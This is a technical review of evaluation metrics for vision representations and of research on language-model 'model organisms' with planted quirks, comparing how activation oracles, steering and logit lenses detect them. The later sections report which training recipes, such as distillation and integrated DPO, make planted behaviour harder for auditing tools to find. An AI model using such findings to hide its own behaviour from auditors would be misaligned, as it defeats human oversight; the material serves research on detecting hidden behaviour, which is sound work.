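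### Four measures of spread

Arputharaj and colleagues tested several measures of spread on the final features of their 260 models. Let X be an N × d table of features, with one row per picture and one column per coordinate, where d is the width.

- *RankMe*, the metric that Garrido and colleagues introduced, is the effective rank of X.
- *RankMe divided by width* is the share of the available directions that the features use.
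- *NE-Sum* is the total variance of the features divided by the variance in the largest direction.
- *Self-Cluster* measures how closely the features point in the same direction, compared with vectors spread evenly in all directions.

If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along the main directions, and X̃ is X with every row scaled to length 1, the last two are

$$\text{NE-Sum}=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\lambda_1},\qquad \text{Self-Cluster}=\frac{\lVert\tilde X\tilde X^\top\rVert_F^2-E}{N^2-E},\qquad E=N+\frac{N(N-1)}{d}$$

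The squared norm adds up the squared cosine similarities between all pairs of pictures, and E is its expected value for evenly spread vectors. (The published formula leaves out the square, but without it the measure wouldn't run from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete collapse.)

RankMe and NE-Sum can give very different results for the same features. With five coordinates and variances of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, RankMe is 4.76 out of a possible 5, but NE-Sum is only 8/4 = 2, because a single large direction lowers it sharply.

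Self-Cluster also depends on whether the features share a common component. Suppose each picture's features have 100 coordinates and are the sum of two vectors: a fixed vector of length 3 that all pictures share, and a vector of length 1 in a random direction, drawn separately for each picture. Two pictures then typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The average squared similarity is about 0.81, and Self-Cluster is (0.81 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.81. These features look nearly collapsed, but a linear classifier can separate the pictures as well as it could without the fixed vector.

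### Self-supervised and supervised models compared

Of the 260 models, 32 were self-supervised, 209 were supervised, and 19 combined both kinds of training. Arputharaj and colleagues fitted a linear probe for each model and dataset and recorded its test accuracy. They computed Spearman correlations between metrics and accuracy, and tested their significance using a cluster bootstrap and a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The last two columns of this table count the significant correlations over six datasets, which cover everyday objects (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), food, flowers, scenes (Places-365) and satellite images (EuroSAT).

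| Metric | CIFAR-100, self-supervised | CIFAR-100, supervised | Significant, self-supervised | Significant, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.23 | 0.30 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| RankMe divided by width | 0.61 | −0.36 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6, both negative |
| NE-Sum | 0.66 | 0.12 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6, one negative |
| Self-Cluster | −0.81 | −0.03 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.69 | −0.56 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

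Self-Cluster fits the argument about collapse well. Among the self-supervised models, those with more evenly spread features were more accurate on everything except satellite images. The supervised models showed no such relationship. On a dataset of textures, outside the main six, the correlation changed sign, from −0.68 for self-supervised models to +0.37 for supervised ones, both significant.

The reversal for RankMe divided by width probably comes from differences in network width. Larger networks in a family tend to have wider features and higher accuracy. If effective rank grows more slowly than width, dividing by width gives the more accurate networks lower scores. For example, an effective rank of 400 is 78% of a width of 512, but an effective rank of 1,200 is only 59% of a width of 2,048. The ResNets show this pattern. On CIFAR-100, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with RankMe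 but −0.42 with RankMe divided by width, though the second correlation was not significant. In simulated features whose variances followed a decaying power law, RankMe divided by width also fell as width increased, so the division doesn't fully remove the effect of width.

### Architecture and width

All 63 RegNets and 58 of the 64 ResNets had supervised training, so comparing objectives partly means comparing architectures. The published list also labels three models as self-supervised even though their last training stage was fine-tuning on ImageNet.

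Self-Cluster's correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-100 was −0.76 within the ResNets, nearly all of them supervised, and −0.33 within the RegNets, which is still significant. The metric may therefore still be informative about some kinds of supervised network, even though the correlation across all supervised models was −0.03. Vision transformers partly explain that weak overall correlation. Many of those trained with labels had Self-Cluster values close to 1, while the self-supervised ones had values close to 0. If the features of all images shared a large component, Self-Cluster would be close to 1 without any harm to a linear probe, but the study didn't test this explanation.

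Within architecture families, RankMe also succeeded on datasets other than CIFAR-100. It correlated positively with accuracy in all 24 combinations of four families and six datasets, and 23 of these correlations were significant. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that mixing architectures in the full pool hides a real relationship, and they advise against ranking models from different families together.

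Their results for models of similar width are less favourable to RankMe. They split the pool into four bands by width, and on CIFAR-100 the correlation between RankMe and accuracy was −0.28, −0.03, −0.05 and 0.51, from narrowest to widest. Only the last was significant. Much of RankMe's success within families may therefore come from bigger networks having wider features. Each band mixes architectures, which could also weaken the correlations, but intrinsic dimension still correlated significantly with accuracy in all four bands (−0.68, −0.42, −0.80 and −0.66). A test within groups that share both architecture and width would separate the two explanations.

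### The choice of probe

The results also depend on how researchers measure accuracy. As a check, Arputharaj and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test image the label of the most similar training image. Self-Cluster's correlation on CIFAR-100 strengthened from −0.81 to −0.93 for self-supervised models and from −0.03 to −0.45 for supervised ones. The correlation for supervised models became significant on all six datasets. For vision transformers, the correlation strengthened from −0.14 to −0.89.

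A nearest-neighbour classifier compares whole feature vectors, so a large shared component or a few dominant directions can hide useful differences. A linear probe can learn to give those directions little weight. The claim that Self-Cluster works only for self-supervised models therefore holds for linear probes but not for nearest-neighbour classification, where the sign was the same under both objectives.

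The choice of probe had the opposite effect on the *condition number* κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of X. The correlation between κ and accuracy was 0.33 on CIFAR-100 and 0.55 on EuroSAT with the linear probe, but 0.04 and 0.33 with the nearest-neighbour classifier. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that most of κ's apparent success came from how they fitted the linear probe. They used the exact formula for regularised least squares, in which κ affects how sensitive the solution is to small changes in the data.

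That conclusion needs qualification, because models with a higher κ had higher accuracy, even though a high κ should make the solution less reliable. For a subset of the models, linear probes trained by gradient descent gave about the same correlation on CIFAR-100 (0.35), so the effect seems to apply to linear probes in general and not just to one solver. Width may be responsible here too, because κ tends to grow with width and a linear probe can make good use of extra coordinates. In either case, κ reflects the probe more than the quality of the features.

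The power-law exponent α had a different problem, because its correlation with accuracy can change sign depending on the fitted range, and no theory establishes which range is right. On the flower dataset, the correlation over all models was +0.32 when the fitted range ended at 90% of the spectrum and −0.29 when it ended halfway, both significant. With that caveat, α also appeared to work under only one objective. Among self-supervised models, a lower α was associated with higher accuracy, with correlations of −0.62 on CIFAR-100 and −0.70 on ImageNet, compared with 0.16 and −0.05 for supervised models.

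### Where intrinsic dimension fails

Intrinsic dimension was the most consistent metric. Its correlation had the same sign under both objectives on five of the six datasets. The metric hardly depended on the probe, and controlling for the number of parameters still left partial correlations of −0.43 on CIFAR-100 and −0.67 on ImageNet.

The metric was less useful on some tasks. The partial correlation was only −0.02 on scenes, and for supervised models the metric was not significant on food, scenes or satellite images. Arputharaj and colleagues suggest that a low intrinsic dimension reflects how well the features separate broad categories of object, which would explain why the metric helps less on other tasks.

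The metric failed completely on satellite images. With the nearest-neighbour classifier, its correlation was +0.52 for self-supervised models and −0.36 for supervised ones, both significant. Someone who learned from supervised models to prefer low values would therefore choose badly among self-supervised ones. Architecture also caused failures. Among the ResNets, the correlation was −0.06 on CIFAR-100 and +0.28 on food, and it was significant on only two of the six datasets.

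### Sensitivity to changes in the input

All these metrics describe how the features of many pictures are arranged. Chung and Kim (2026) argue in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* that such measures miss how a network represents combinations of features. They tested 26 pretrained vision encoders on a task called *binding*. Each trial used a picture of two shapes, such as a circle to the left of a square, and four candidate matches. The correct candidate had the same shapes in the same positions but in different colours. The wrong ones swapped the shapes or repeated one of them. The candidate whose features had the highest cosine similarity to the original's was taken as the encoder's answer, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

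The global measures barely correlated with binding accuracy. The correlation was 0.11 for *isotropy*, the share of the variance outside the largest direction. Isotropy equals 1 − 1/NE-Sum, so it ranks networks exactly as NE-Sum does. NE-Sum had been significant for self-supervised models on all six of Arputharaj and colleagues' datasets, but here the pool mixed training objectives and the target behaviour was different. The correlation was 0.10 for a participation ratio of the variances and 0.02 for isotropy within small neighbourhoods.

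Chung and Kim then measured how the features respond to small changes in one picture. The *Jacobian* J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Its singular values σᵢ give the strength of the response to changes in different directions, and the *Jacobian effective rank* summarises how evenly the response is spread over them:

$$\mathrm{JER}=\frac{\big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}$$

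The measure called "effective rank" here is a participation ratio of the Jacobian's singular values, not the entropy-based effective rank. Computing the whole Jacobian would take too long, so the ratio uses k = 32 singular values estimated from random directions and therefore can't exceed 32. Averaged over 100 ImageNet images, it had a correlation of 0.69 with binding accuracy.

| Encoder | Architecture | Objective | Isotropy | JER | Binding accuracy |
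|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | ResNet-50 | Decorrelation | 0.91 | 28.8 | 44.6% |
| VICReg | ResNet-50 | Decorrelation | 0.91 | 28.8 | 43.6% |
| SwAV | ResNet-50 | Clustering | 0.89 | 29.9 | 34.0% |
| DINOv2 | ViT-S/14 | Self-distillation | 0.94 | 26.8 | 27.0% |
| MAE | ViT-B/16 | Masked prediction | 0.33 | 27.9 | 18.2% |
| ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt-Large | Supervised | 0.89 | 14.1 | 16.0% |
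| CLIP | ViT-B/16 | Caption matching | 0.91 | 20.8 | 13.8% |

Barlow Twins and CLIP have the same isotropy but very different binding accuracy, and their JERs also differ. When given random noise as input, untrained versions of the networks had a JER of about 31 almost regardless of architecture, so the differences between the trained encoders came mostly from training. JER measured on noise had a somewhat weaker correlation with binding accuracy (0.62) and a rank correlation of only 0.38.

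#### Three ResNets

The three encoders with the best binding accuracy also have the highest JER, and they are the only ResNets in the pool. The correlation falls to about 0.46 over the other 23 encoders. No transformer in the pool was trained with a decorrelation objective, so it is impossible to tell from these data whether the objective or the architecture explains the top scores. Controlling for the number of parameters also lowers the correlation, to 0.54.

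Binding accuracy is hard to interpret here. Eighteen of the 26 encoders scored below 20%, which is too low to be explained by chance over 500 trials, so they must have systematically preferred a wrong picture. Among these encoders, a higher JER may be associated with a weaker preference for the wrong picture rather than with any ability to bind shapes to positions.

A second test is more convincing because it holds the objective fixed. Chung and Kim compared 13 versions of CLIP that differed in training data and size on SugarCrepe, a benchmark in which the model chooses which of two similar captions fits a photograph. JER again had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.70 after they controlled for architecture and ImageNet accuracy, and 0.97 among the four versions with the same architecture, though four models are very few. This is evidence that JER ranks networks trained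 with the same objective, at least for CLIP.

#### What each objective constrains

Chung and Kim explain the differences in JER by what each loss can "see" of the Jacobian. If an alteration changes a picture by a small random amount δ with covariance Σ, the features change by about Jδ, and their covariance for that picture is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(J\delta)=J\Sigma J^\top$$

They argue that Barlow Twins and VICReg act directly on this matrix because both penalise correlations between features. This should make the rows of J more independent and raise JER. Other objectives affect the Jacobian only in certain directions. CLIP's loss, for instance, depends on how the features move relative to the captions, so it does little to constrain sensitivity in other directions. Supervised training mainly constrains the directions that separate the classes.

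The argument has a gap for Barlow Twins, whose loss uses the correlations between the features of two altered copies. If the alterations are δ₁ and δ₂,

$$\mathbb E\big[(z+J\delta_1)(z+J\delta_2)^\top\big]=\mathbb E[zz^\top]+\mathbb E\big[J\delta_1\delta_2^\top J^\top\big]$$

where z is the unaltered picture's features. If the two alterations are independent and average to zero, the last term vanishes, and what remains is the spread of features *across* pictures. That is the kind of global geometry which failed to predict binding. The argument works better for VICReg, which penalises correlations within each set of copies. But another part of VICReg's loss pulls the two copies together, which shrinks the same matrix JΣJᵀ.

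If this explanation is right, SwAV's clustering objective should constrain the Jacobian only weakly, yet SwAV has the highest JER of all 26 encoders. It uses the same ResNet-50 architecture as Barlow Twins and VICReg. Training the same architecture with each objective on the same images would test the explanation much better.

### The interpretability of single units

The metrics so far summarise all of a network's features together. Older work tests whether people can understand its individual units, meaning single neurons or channels. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automates a test that earlier researchers had run with people. In the original test, a participant sees some pictures that activate a unit strongly and some that activate it weakly, then guesses which of two new pictures activates it more. If the participant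 usually guesses right, the unit responds to something people can recognise.

The *Machine Interpretability Score* replaces the participant with DreamSim, a model of how similar two pictures look to people. With s(q, E) for the average similarity between a new picture and a set of examples, the probability of a correct choice is

$$p=\operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(a\,\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

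The score is the average of p over 20 such tasks, and a is a constant fitted to a small share of the human results. Over 767 units from nine models, the score correlated at 0.80 with human performance, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to predict which untested units in two networks would be most and least interpretable, and an experiment with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

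They then applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy had lower scores, with a rank correlation of about −0.6.

The main analysis pools 835 models that differ in architecture and training data, so it does not show whether the correlation between accuracy and interpretability holds among models with the same recipe. Newer recipes may have raised accuracy and lowered interpretability separately. Architecture could have a similar effect, since a layer's type and width also affected its interpretability score. People had checked the score on only nine models, so it might work less well on networks trained in other ways.

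One experiment did keep the training recipe fixed. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and computed the score after each one. The score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then fell for the rest of training as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. The negative relation between score and accuracy can therefore arise without a change of recipe. But the experiment compared successive stages of one network, and the relation might not hold across finished networks trained with the same recipe.

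Later work hasn't settled the question. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measured how well people could interpret six vision foundation models and found no significant correlation with ImageNet accuracy. Its three correlations were −0.48, −0.48 and −0.60, which are close to the 2024 result. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in size to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. A more informative finding is that DINOv2 and SigLIP matched CLIP's accuracy but scored about 8 points lower on one interpretability measure. Training can evidently change how interpretable a model is without changing its accuracy, although these models differ in their data as well as their objectives.

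## Comparing language models that behave alike but were trained differently

To test a tool for revealing hidden behaviour, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. They make these *model organisms* by training ordinary language models to show a chosen habit, or *quirk*. The metric is the tool's score on the model, and the target behaviour is the quirk. The score shouldn't depend much on how the model acquired the quirk if it is to be useful on models trained elsewhere.

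### Matching on behaviour

If two models show a quirk to different degrees, their interpretability scores may differ for that reason alone. Suppose a tool's score is always half the percentage of relevant responses that show the quirk. A model trained by method A shows the quirk in 80% of these responses and scores 40, while a model trained by method B shows it in 40% and scores 20. Method A would seem to make models easier to interpret, even though the tool works equally well on both.

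The usual solution is to match the models on how often they show the quirk. Researchers write prompts that should bring it out and record the share of responses that show it. For each training method, they adjust the learning rate and the amount of data, and keep the checkpoint whose share is closest to a common target. They then measure the share again on new prompts, because the chosen checkpoint may have looked closest partly by chance. With 435 prompts and a true rate of 30%, the standard error of each share is √(0.3 × 0.7/435) ≈ 2.2 percentage points. The measured shares of two models with the same true rate will therefore often differ by several points, and by more than 6 in about one comparison in 20.

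Researchers could instead leave the models unmatched and correct for the quirk rate with a regression. They would then have to assume how the score depends on the rate, and the correction works badly if the methods produce rates that don't overlap. Matching avoids this assumption, but different methods then need different amounts of training to reach the same rate, so researchers end up comparing whole training recipes rather than methods with everything else equal.

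### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The suspicion that model organisms are unrealistically easy to interpret comes largely from Minder, Dumas and colleagues' *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They studied 33 organisms built on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each organism, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. They then took the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens and averaged it over the samples.

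The activation difference often revealed the quirk, even though the text was unrelated to it. One model had learned to favour cats from training on sequences of numbers, and the researchers decoded words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" from its activation difference. An AI agent with access to such information did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

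Minder and colleagues suggest that this is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards that subject regardless of the input. When they removed the shift, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data, as this explanation predicts. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift, but sometimes the model also learned the quirk less well. A fall in readability after mixing could therefore partly reflect a weaker quirk, which is the problem matching addresses.

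### One quirk, seven training methods

*The Model Organism Lottery*, which first appeared in July 2026, compared training methods after matching the models on behaviour. It used three harmless quirks, each consisting of a trigger and a reaction:

- *CakeBake* models give false advice about baking cakes. They draw on eight invented facts, for instance that the oven should be at 450°F or that the butter should come straight from the freezer.
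- *ItalianFood* models favour Italian dishes when the conversation is about food.
- *MilitarySubmarine* models bring up submarines when the conversation is about military matters.

Two of the training methods use *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce given text one token at a time. *Transcript distillation* uses an assistant's replies that show the quirk. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* uses AI-written documents, such as news articles, advertisements and résumés, that convey the quirk indirectly.

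The third method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to reply y after prompt x, and π₀ the same probability before this stage of training. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the loss is

$$L=-\ln\operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

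where β is a constant. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. In the cake pairs, the two replies differed only in a single fact, so the style and subject they shared should largely cancel out. Supervised fine-tuning has no such comparison, and the model learns the style of the examples along with the quirk.

The researchers used each of these three methods with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which gives six recipes. All six are *post-hoc*, meaning they start from a model that has finished its normal training. The seventh recipe, *integrated* DPO, reruns a stage of that normal training with the quirk built into the data. Modified or added pairs made up less than 2.5% of the full set of roughly 378,000. The integrated recipe comes closer to how a real model might pick up an unwanted habit, but it requires access to the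 original training data, so the main experiments used OLMo 2 1B, whose data are public. The researchers also trained models based on Gemma 3 1B, to which they first added a DPO stage with OLMo's data.

Combining three quirks, seven recipes and two base models produced 42 organisms. Training the seven OLMo cake models with two more data orders added 14, and training five of the OLMo submarine models on newly generated data added five. The total was 61.

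A revision in October added 96 models made by *distillation*, in which a student model without the quirk is trained on the replies of a teacher that has it. The teachers were the 42 organisms, plus six ordinary models instructed to show the quirk. Each teacher had two students, one of which was also trained on the teacher's replies to unrelated prompts. Teacher and student always had different base models, because models with the same base can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits.

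### How close the match was

The *quirk expression rate* is the share of responses that show the quirk. A language model judged one response to each of 435 relevant prompts. The OLMo models in the main comparison had rates of 23 to 31% for cakes, 9 to 15% for Italian food and 75 to 81% for submarines. The unmodified model had rates of 3%, 3% and 21%, respectively.

The researchers report that every trained model was within 6 percentage points of the integrated DPO model with the same quirk and base, except the two OLMo cake models trained on synthetic documents, which were 6 and 7 points lower. Their full results include a few other exceptions outside the main comparison. In one repeated cake run, for example, the rates were 33.6% for integrated DPO and 24.1% for post-hoc DPO with mixing.

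A gap of 6 points also matters more when the rates are low. The OLMo ItalianFood models had rates from 9.2% to 14.5%, compared with 3.0% for the unmodified model, so training had raised the rate almost twice as much in the highest model as in the lowest. The submarine models therefore match each other much more closely than the Italian food models do.

The recipes also needed very different amounts of training. Training OLMo to have the ItalianFood quirk took only 224 examples with unmixed synthetic documents, whereas the integrated run used all 378,301 preference pairs, most of them unrelated to the quirk. The two runs' learning rates differed by a factor of ten. Any of these differences could affect the tools' scores.

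The researchers also checked the models' behaviour outside the trigger in two ways. On 1,000 general prompts, the trained models in the main results showed their quirk in only 0.14% of responses on average. In the second check, an AI investigator read the models' replies to 20 unrelated prompts, without access to their internals, and tried to guess the quirk. It usually failed, but it did fairly well on the OLMo submarine models trained on synthetic documents. The main results exclude these models, their Gemma counterparts and the students of both.

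### Four tools and a noise floor

All four tools worked on the difference between an organism's activations and those of the model from which it came:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. An AI investigator read its descriptions and guessed the quirk, and AI judges decided whether the guess was right.
- *Activation steering* adds the average activation difference to the model's activations while it writes, which exaggerates the effect of the training. An investigator compared steered with unsteered replies, and a judge rated its guess from 1 to 5.
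- The *logit lens* applies the model's final layer to activations from earlier layers, turning them into probabilities for words. The score is the total probability of quirk-related words among the top 100.
- The *Jacobian lens* does the same after correcting for how later layers would transform the activations.

In a further test with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features with verbal labels, only one of twelve models scored above the level expected from noise.

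They estimated this *noise floor* by scoring models for quirks they didn't have. For instance, judging a cake model's results as if its quirk were about submarines shows how often the procedure finds submarines by accident. For activation oracles, the floor was at most 6.4% at one layer and zero at the other. Nearly all the false findings came from one prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines. The logit lens was noisier, and many of its scores fell below the floor.

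### Rankings that change with the quirk

Models with the same quirk and similar quirk rates had very different scores. These are the logit-lens results for the OLMo submarine models at the last two of the model's 16 layers:

| Recipe | Quirk rate | Score at second-to-last layer | Score at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Post-hoc DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
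| Post-hoc DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At the last layer, the scores differ by a factor of 20, and the model with the highest quirk rate has the lowest score. The model trained on unmixed transcripts has the highest score at the last layer but the lowest score one layer earlier. *The Model Organism Lottery* reports each model's best layer, which is reasonable for measuring what a tool can find, but an auditor who doesn't know the quirk can't tell which layer that is.

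The ranking of training recipes also changed from one quirk to another, and often from one base model to the other. For the Italian food quirk, activation oracles and steering produced largely similar rankings on OLMo and Gemma, but for the cake quirk the two models' rankings differed substantially. For submarine models, the ranking also changed with the source of the training data, and models trained on newly generated data were generally harder to interpret than those trained on adapted versions of existing data.

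The most consistent result was that integrated DPO had the lowest or second-lowest score with activation oracles and steering for essentially every quirk and both base models. The paper notes one exception with the logit lens, a high score on Italian food. But that score came from a middle layer where, according to the paper's appendix, the Italian-food results did not exceed the noise floor.

Changing the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the gaps between recipes are not just random variation between runs. But this test used only the cake quirk, which the tools generally detected poorly. Scores near zero can't vary much, so repeating the test on the submarine quirk would have been more informative.

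The scores depended heavily on access to the original model. Without it, the last-layer score for the submarine model trained on unmixed transcripts fell from 0.687 to about 0.00001. Activation oracles gave all the ItalianFood models roughly equal scores when they used only the organisms' activations, but very different scores when they used the differences from the original model's activations. Conclusions about which recipe is easiest to interpret therefore also depend on whether the auditor has a model for comparison, and developers of real systems often have no obvious one to use.

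### Distilled models

Distillation had a larger and more consistent effect than any other change. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the trained models and 16.3% in the students of trained teachers, and the students' average was lower for every quirk and base model. Students of DPO teachers were the hardest to interpret, at 5.6%, compared with 21.7% for students of synthetic-document teachers and 28.9% for students of transcript teachers.

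The researchers suggest that the tools partly detect the unnatural style of a post-hoc organism's training data. A student is trained only on the teacher's replies, which express the quirk in the teacher's ordinary style. If so, a high score on a standard organism may partly reflect the tool's ability to detect fine-tuning on unusual text.

The students of the six prompted teachers complicate this explanation, because activation oracles did well on them even though they also learned from a model's replies. But those teachers showed their quirk in up to 12.5% of replies to unrelated prompts, so their students may have learned a broader and more visible habit.

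Distillation also takes little compute. An integrated run took about four hours on four high-end processors, whereas a typical post-hoc run took half an hour on one. Students of post-hoc DPO teachers were harder to interpret than the integrated models (6.0% against 10.8%), so benchmark builders can create difficult test cases without rerunning a full training stage.

### Mixing in unrelated data

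Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into the training set made quirks harder to read. According to *The Model Organism Lottery*, one unrelated example for every ten about the quirk was enough to do this. The newer study found no consistent effect with equal amounts of each. In eight comparisons of OLMo models using activation oracles, mixing substantially lowered the score in two, substantially raised it in two and hardly changed it in four. Logit-lens scores tended to be lower after mixing, but many were too close to noise to compare.

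Matching the models' quirk rates may explain part of the disagreement, because mixed models often needed more examples of the quirk to reach the same rate. For the OLMo cake quirk, post-hoc DPO used 2,688 pairs without mixing and 13,504 with it, about 6,750 of which concerned the quirk. The extra training could have strengthened the traces that dilution weakened. The studies also differed in their models, quirks and tools, so this is only one possible explanation. About 36% of the dataset used for most of the mixing in the newer experiment consisted of duplicates, which makes the comparison harder still.

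A mixed organism isn't always a harder test for a tool. The effect on students also varied. Adding the teacher's replies to unrelated prompts lowered activation-oracle accuracy by 17.4 points on average for students of transcript teachers, but raised it by 9.8 points for students of synthetic-document teachers.

### Limits and replies

Both base models have only about a billion parameters, and a fondness for submarines is very different from deception or deliberate underperformance. A larger model with a more complicated quirk might show smaller or larger differences between training recipes. Integrated DPO also changes only one late stage of training. The researchers expect quirks introduced at earlier stages to be harder to detect, but they didn't test this.

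The study matched each quirk at only one rate, so it can't show how a tool's score rises as the quirk gets stronger. A single rate also describes little of a model's behaviour. In a LessWrong post about *The Model Organism Lottery*, the team said they suspected their models still differed in ways the rate didn't capture, and asked readers for better ways to match them.

*How to train your model organism*, published in October 2026, reports that two of the cake models had equal quirk rates, but one replied normally to everyday questions while the other repeated itself. Both rates were 71% in this test, compared with about 30% in the original one, so even the quirk rate depends on how researchers measure it. Across 19 of these organisms, the paper also reports a link between capability and readability with the logit lens, whose performance correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general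 knowledge and at 0.61 with the quality of ordinary conversation.

This could explain some of the variation between recipes, since a damaged model may also represent its quirk less clearly. But the 19 models come from at most seven recipes, so there are few independent cases. The same paper's work on 80 decision-rule models is better evidence because it compares each model with a retrained version of itself. The original models were trained with supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers taught the same rules again with DPO. The logit lens tended to improve most at helping an agent identify the rule where general abilities had recovered most.

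But the relationship doesn't always hold. The paper also describes 163 versions of a medical model with 8 billion parameters, each with a planted bias about a patient's sex, age or race. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the racial bias in models with higher medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about the sex bias in models with better conversational quality (−0.40). Researchers therefore can't correct a tool's score simply by adjusting for a model's general ability.

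*Would this change your answer?* (2026), by other researchers, cites the warning about training methods when discussing tests on planted behaviours. It adds that it is unclear whether a tool that helps in such tests would also help with behaviours that arise naturally.

### Why equal behaviour leaves the internals open

Better matching would remove some of these differences, but probably not all. D'Amour and colleagues gave the general reason in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which model it produces may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed. In one experiment, image classifiers that differed only in seed had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images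 but varied much more on corrupted ones. The 50 BERT models that sharpness failed to rank are another example, since they differed widely only on trick questions.

Models can differ internally even if they give the same output for every possible input. For example, the function XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One network could compute it as "a or b, but not both", and another as "a without b, or b without a". The first network contains a unit that turns on only when both inputs are 1, and the second doesn't. A tool that looks for such a unit would find it only in the first network, and no test of behaviour could have predicted which network that would be.

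Even a single network may not have a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR and searched exhaustively for explanations. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and several interpretations of a given circuit, all of which passed standard tests. So when a tool produces different explanations for two models, the models may work differently, or both explanations may fit both models. The modular-addition networks of Sager and colleagues differed less, because they used the same algorithm but spread it over different numbers of neurons.

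### Equal accuracy after different histories

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether a long final period of identical training makes the internals of two small image classifiers converge. The networks started from the same weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence.

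Mutlu compared their activations using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). If X and Y are the two networks' tables of activations for the same pictures, with each column's average subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA equals 1 if the tables differ only by a rotation and a uniform scaling. Mutlu's measure of difference is 1 minus the average CKA over two layers.

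Of 20 pairs, 16 met the matching standard, which required both networks to be at least 97% accurate and their accuracies to be within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The average difference between the networks in these 16 pairs was 0.139. In a separate experiment with five pairs, the difference was 0.153 after 10,000 updates of shared training and 0.190 after 50,000. With so few pairs, the increase could be due to chance, but the networks showed no sign of converging. The difference also appeared when the two early tasks used the same ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90° in the other.

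The networks did not behave equivalently either. After 10,000 updates, average accuracy was 98.6% for one order and 98.5% for the other, and the paired networks disagreed on 2.7% of pictures. At least one network must be wrong whenever two disagree, so networks this accurate could disagree on at most 2.9%. If accuracy and disagreement were measured on the same test pictures, the paired networks made almost entirely different mistakes despite their similar accuracy.

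The size of the difference in activations is hard to interpret because CKA can change even when the network's output doesn't. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with equally large activations. Doubling one neuron's activations lowers CKA from 1 to 5/(√2 × √17) ≈ 0.86, a difference of 0.14, which is about as large as the one Mutlu found. In a ReLU network like Mutlu's, halving that neuron's outgoing weights would cancel the doubling and leave every answer unchanged. Part of the measured difference could therefore come from rescaled neurons. It would also help to know how much two networks differ when they learn the tasks in the same order but see the pictures in a different sequence.

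Linear probes suggest that both networks kept the information needed for the task. With 500 labelled pictures per digit, probes trained on the two networks' activations differed in accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points. With 50 per digit, the gap was 0.58 points, in favour of the networks that had learned the low digits first. A metric based on probes could therefore rate the same two networks as equal or unequal depending on how much labelled data the probe is trained on.

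### Predicting how a network will respond to further training

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, asked a related question about a network's future behaviour. Small transformers learned addition modulo 97, and Truong saved checkpoints during training. From each checkpoint, training continued in two branches that were identical except that one had three times the weight decay for 200 steps. The *response* was the difference in log test loss between the branches after 500 steps.

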